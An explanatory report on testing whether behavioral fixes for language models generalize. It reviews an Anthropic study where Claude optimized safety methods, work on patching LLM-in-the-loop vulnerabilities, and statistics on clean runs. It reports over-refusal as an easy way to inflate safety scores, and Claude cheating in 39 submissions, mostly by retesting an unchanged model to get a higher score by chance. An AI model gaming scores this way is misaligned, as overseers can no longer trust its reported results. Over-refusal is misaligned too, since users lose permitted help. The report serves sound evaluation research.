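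For each of the ten kinds of misbehavior, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that Claude had not seen. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which a language model invents scenarios and tries to draw out the misbehavior over one, three or five turns of conversation. Models trained with the methods tested this way did better than the untrained model for almost every combination of misbehavior and conversation length. The same methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

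These tests were independent of the optimized benchmarks to different degrees:

| Test | What made it independent | What limited its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen benchmark | The system kept its data out of Claude's reach. | For power seeking and privacy, it was another part of a benchmark that Claude had optimized. The researchers also used it to choose which leading method to test further. |
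| Petri audits | They used new scenarios, and nobody chose a method by its audit score. | They targeted the same misbehavior, and another Claude model both ran and judged them. |
| Larger models | Claude had not trained or scored methods on them. | They faced the same unseen benchmark and the same kind of audit. |

The Petri results are therefore the strongest evidence, although a judge from the same model family as the researcher could share some of its blind spots. The results on the unseen benchmark are also credible, because the methods behind the ten improvements had ranked first before anyone looked at that benchmark.

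A further experiment suggests that the variety of the benchmarks accounted for much of the difference. When Claude optimized for a single benchmark on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks it hadn't optimized for, the same method widened the gap by 11.9 percent on one and closed 2.0 percent of it on the other. Three larger runs, each optimizing for a single jailbreak benchmark, all improved their scores on that benchmark, but their average change on the held-out refusal tests was close to zero.

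Chen and colleagues also found that refusing more was an easy way to raise a safety score. In a week-long run on a larger model, with all ten misbehaviors combined in one score, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers' check for over-refusal rejected it. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. (Petri supplied the score that Claude optimized there, so it was no longer an independent test.)

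Chen and colleagues' check on general ability was much weaker. They used 200 or 300 questions per benchmark and rejected a method only if its score fell clearly, by roughly 11 to 13 points or more. On an instruction-following test, the chosen methods' scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

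Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that fixes optimized on tests can generalize. It also suggests that a small gain on the tests is weak evidence that a fix generalizes. For deception, one of the lowest-ranked methods slightly improved its benchmark score but did worse than the untrained model in the audits.

### Code patches around a model

Developers can sometimes leave the model as it is and patch the software around it. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 41 security flaws that attackers can exploit only through a model's output or decisions. They tested five repair systems on these flaws, each combined with four language models. A patch succeeded only if the software still built, the patch blocked every version of the attack, and normal functions kept working.

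By these standards, 201 of 772 attempts succeeded. Of the 571 failures, 219 (38 percent) kept normal functions working but left the exploit at least partly open, and 120 (21 percent) blocked the exploit but broke normal use. In program repair, the first kind of failure is called an incomplete fix and the second a regression.

LlamaIndex, a tool that lets a model query databases, shows how a patch can block too much. The model could write a database command that created files anywhere on the computer. A repair system blocked commands containing certain words, such as "attach", but this also rejected harmless queries in which such a word was only part of a name. The developers instead configured the database to forbid the dangerous action.

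The chat program ChuanhuChatGPT displayed a model's output without removing harmful web code. The patch cleaned most messages, but those already in a certain format skipped the new check. The developers' fix cleaned every message at the point of display.

Ma and colleagues replayed fixed examples of harmful output instead of running a live model. This makes the tests repeatable and works well for judging the code, but it can't measure how often a model would produce such output.

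### An evaluation design

These results suggest testing a behavioral fix in five ways, and running the original model and a trivial fix through the same tests:

- The exposing prompts show whether the fix does what its developers built it to do.
- Rewordings of those prompts show whether it depends on their exact form.
- New cases of the same behavior, on other subjects, show whether it reaches as far as the developers claim.
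- Harmless near neighbors show whether the fix also suppresses good behavior. For refusals, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.
- General ability tests show damage further away. They also help to interpret the other scores, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that safety judgments become unreliable when a trained model gives incoherent replies.

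The trivial fix, such as blanket refusal, serves as a baseline in the way that Kali did for repair tools.

Suppose developers want to stop a model from accepting wrong subtractions and other false claims. Fix A trains the model on the 20 prompts that exposed the failure, and Fix B trains it on a wide variety of true and false claims. The trivial fix makes the model decline to check any user's claim. The numbers in the table are invented. For false claims, they are the percentage of replies that don't accept the error, and for the last two tests, the percentage of correct answers.

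| Test | Example | Original model | Fix A | Fix B | Always decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing prompts | "I believe 18 − 12 is 5" | 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Rewordings | "My teacher got 5 for 18 − 12" | 30 | 60 | 92 | 100 |
| New cases | A wrong date for a battle | 40 | 45 | 85 | 100 |
| Harmless near neighbors | "I believe 18 − 12 is 6" | 98 | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| General ability | Questions without a user's claim | 70 | 70 | 69 | 70 |

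Fix B changes the behavior much more broadly than Fix A, although it fails on one of the 20 exposing prompts and makes the model slightly worse elsewhere. Fix A does better on the exposing prompts, but its results on the rewordings show that much of this success depends on the original wording. On new cases, it is only five points better than the original model.

The trivial fix of always declining gets a perfect score on every test with a false claim and doesn't affect general ability. It fails only on the harmless neighboring prompts. An arithmetic mean of the five scores would hide this failure, because the trivial fix averages 74.0 and Fix A averages 74.4. With a geometric mean, the trivial fix scores 0, Fix A about 71 and Fix B about 86. Reporting the five scores separately is safer still, because applications differ in how many wrong refusals they can tolerate.

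If the developers use these results to choose between the fixes, they need new prompts to estimate how well the chosen fix works, as Chen and colleagues had with Petri.

### How many clean runs are enough

A language model's replies vary, so a failure can also be absent by luck. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs and its developers apply a fix that does nothing. The chance that the next 20 independent runs are all clean is

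0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The useless fix would therefore pass more than a third of the time. The developers need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the clean result at 95 percent confidence:

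p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 20 clean runs, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 percent, and the shortcut gives 15. The limit falls to about 1 percent with 300 clean runs and about 0.1 percent with 3,000. A fix can therefore pass on 20 prompts and still have a failure rate that most developers would find unacceptable.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent the use the developers care about. Repeating one prompt 300 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only. If the model always chooses the most likely next word, the 300 replies should be identical and count as one observation.

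*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how an 8-billion-parameter model responded to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Each prompt was run four times, and the model refused in 17.5 percent of runs. If every prompt had the same chance of being refused, the model would refuse fewer than one prompt in 1,000 all four times, but it did this for about 9 percent of them. Because refusals were concentrated on particular prompts, testing more prompts would tell developers more about over-refusal than running the same few again.

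Passing a test is also weaker evidence when developers have tried several fixes. If a model fails 5 percent of the time, a useless fix has about a 36 percent chance of passing 20 runs in a row. If developers try five such fixes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.36)^5, or about 89 percent. In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues judged 39 of Claude's 1,601 submissions to be cheating. In 26 of those, Claude retested an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.
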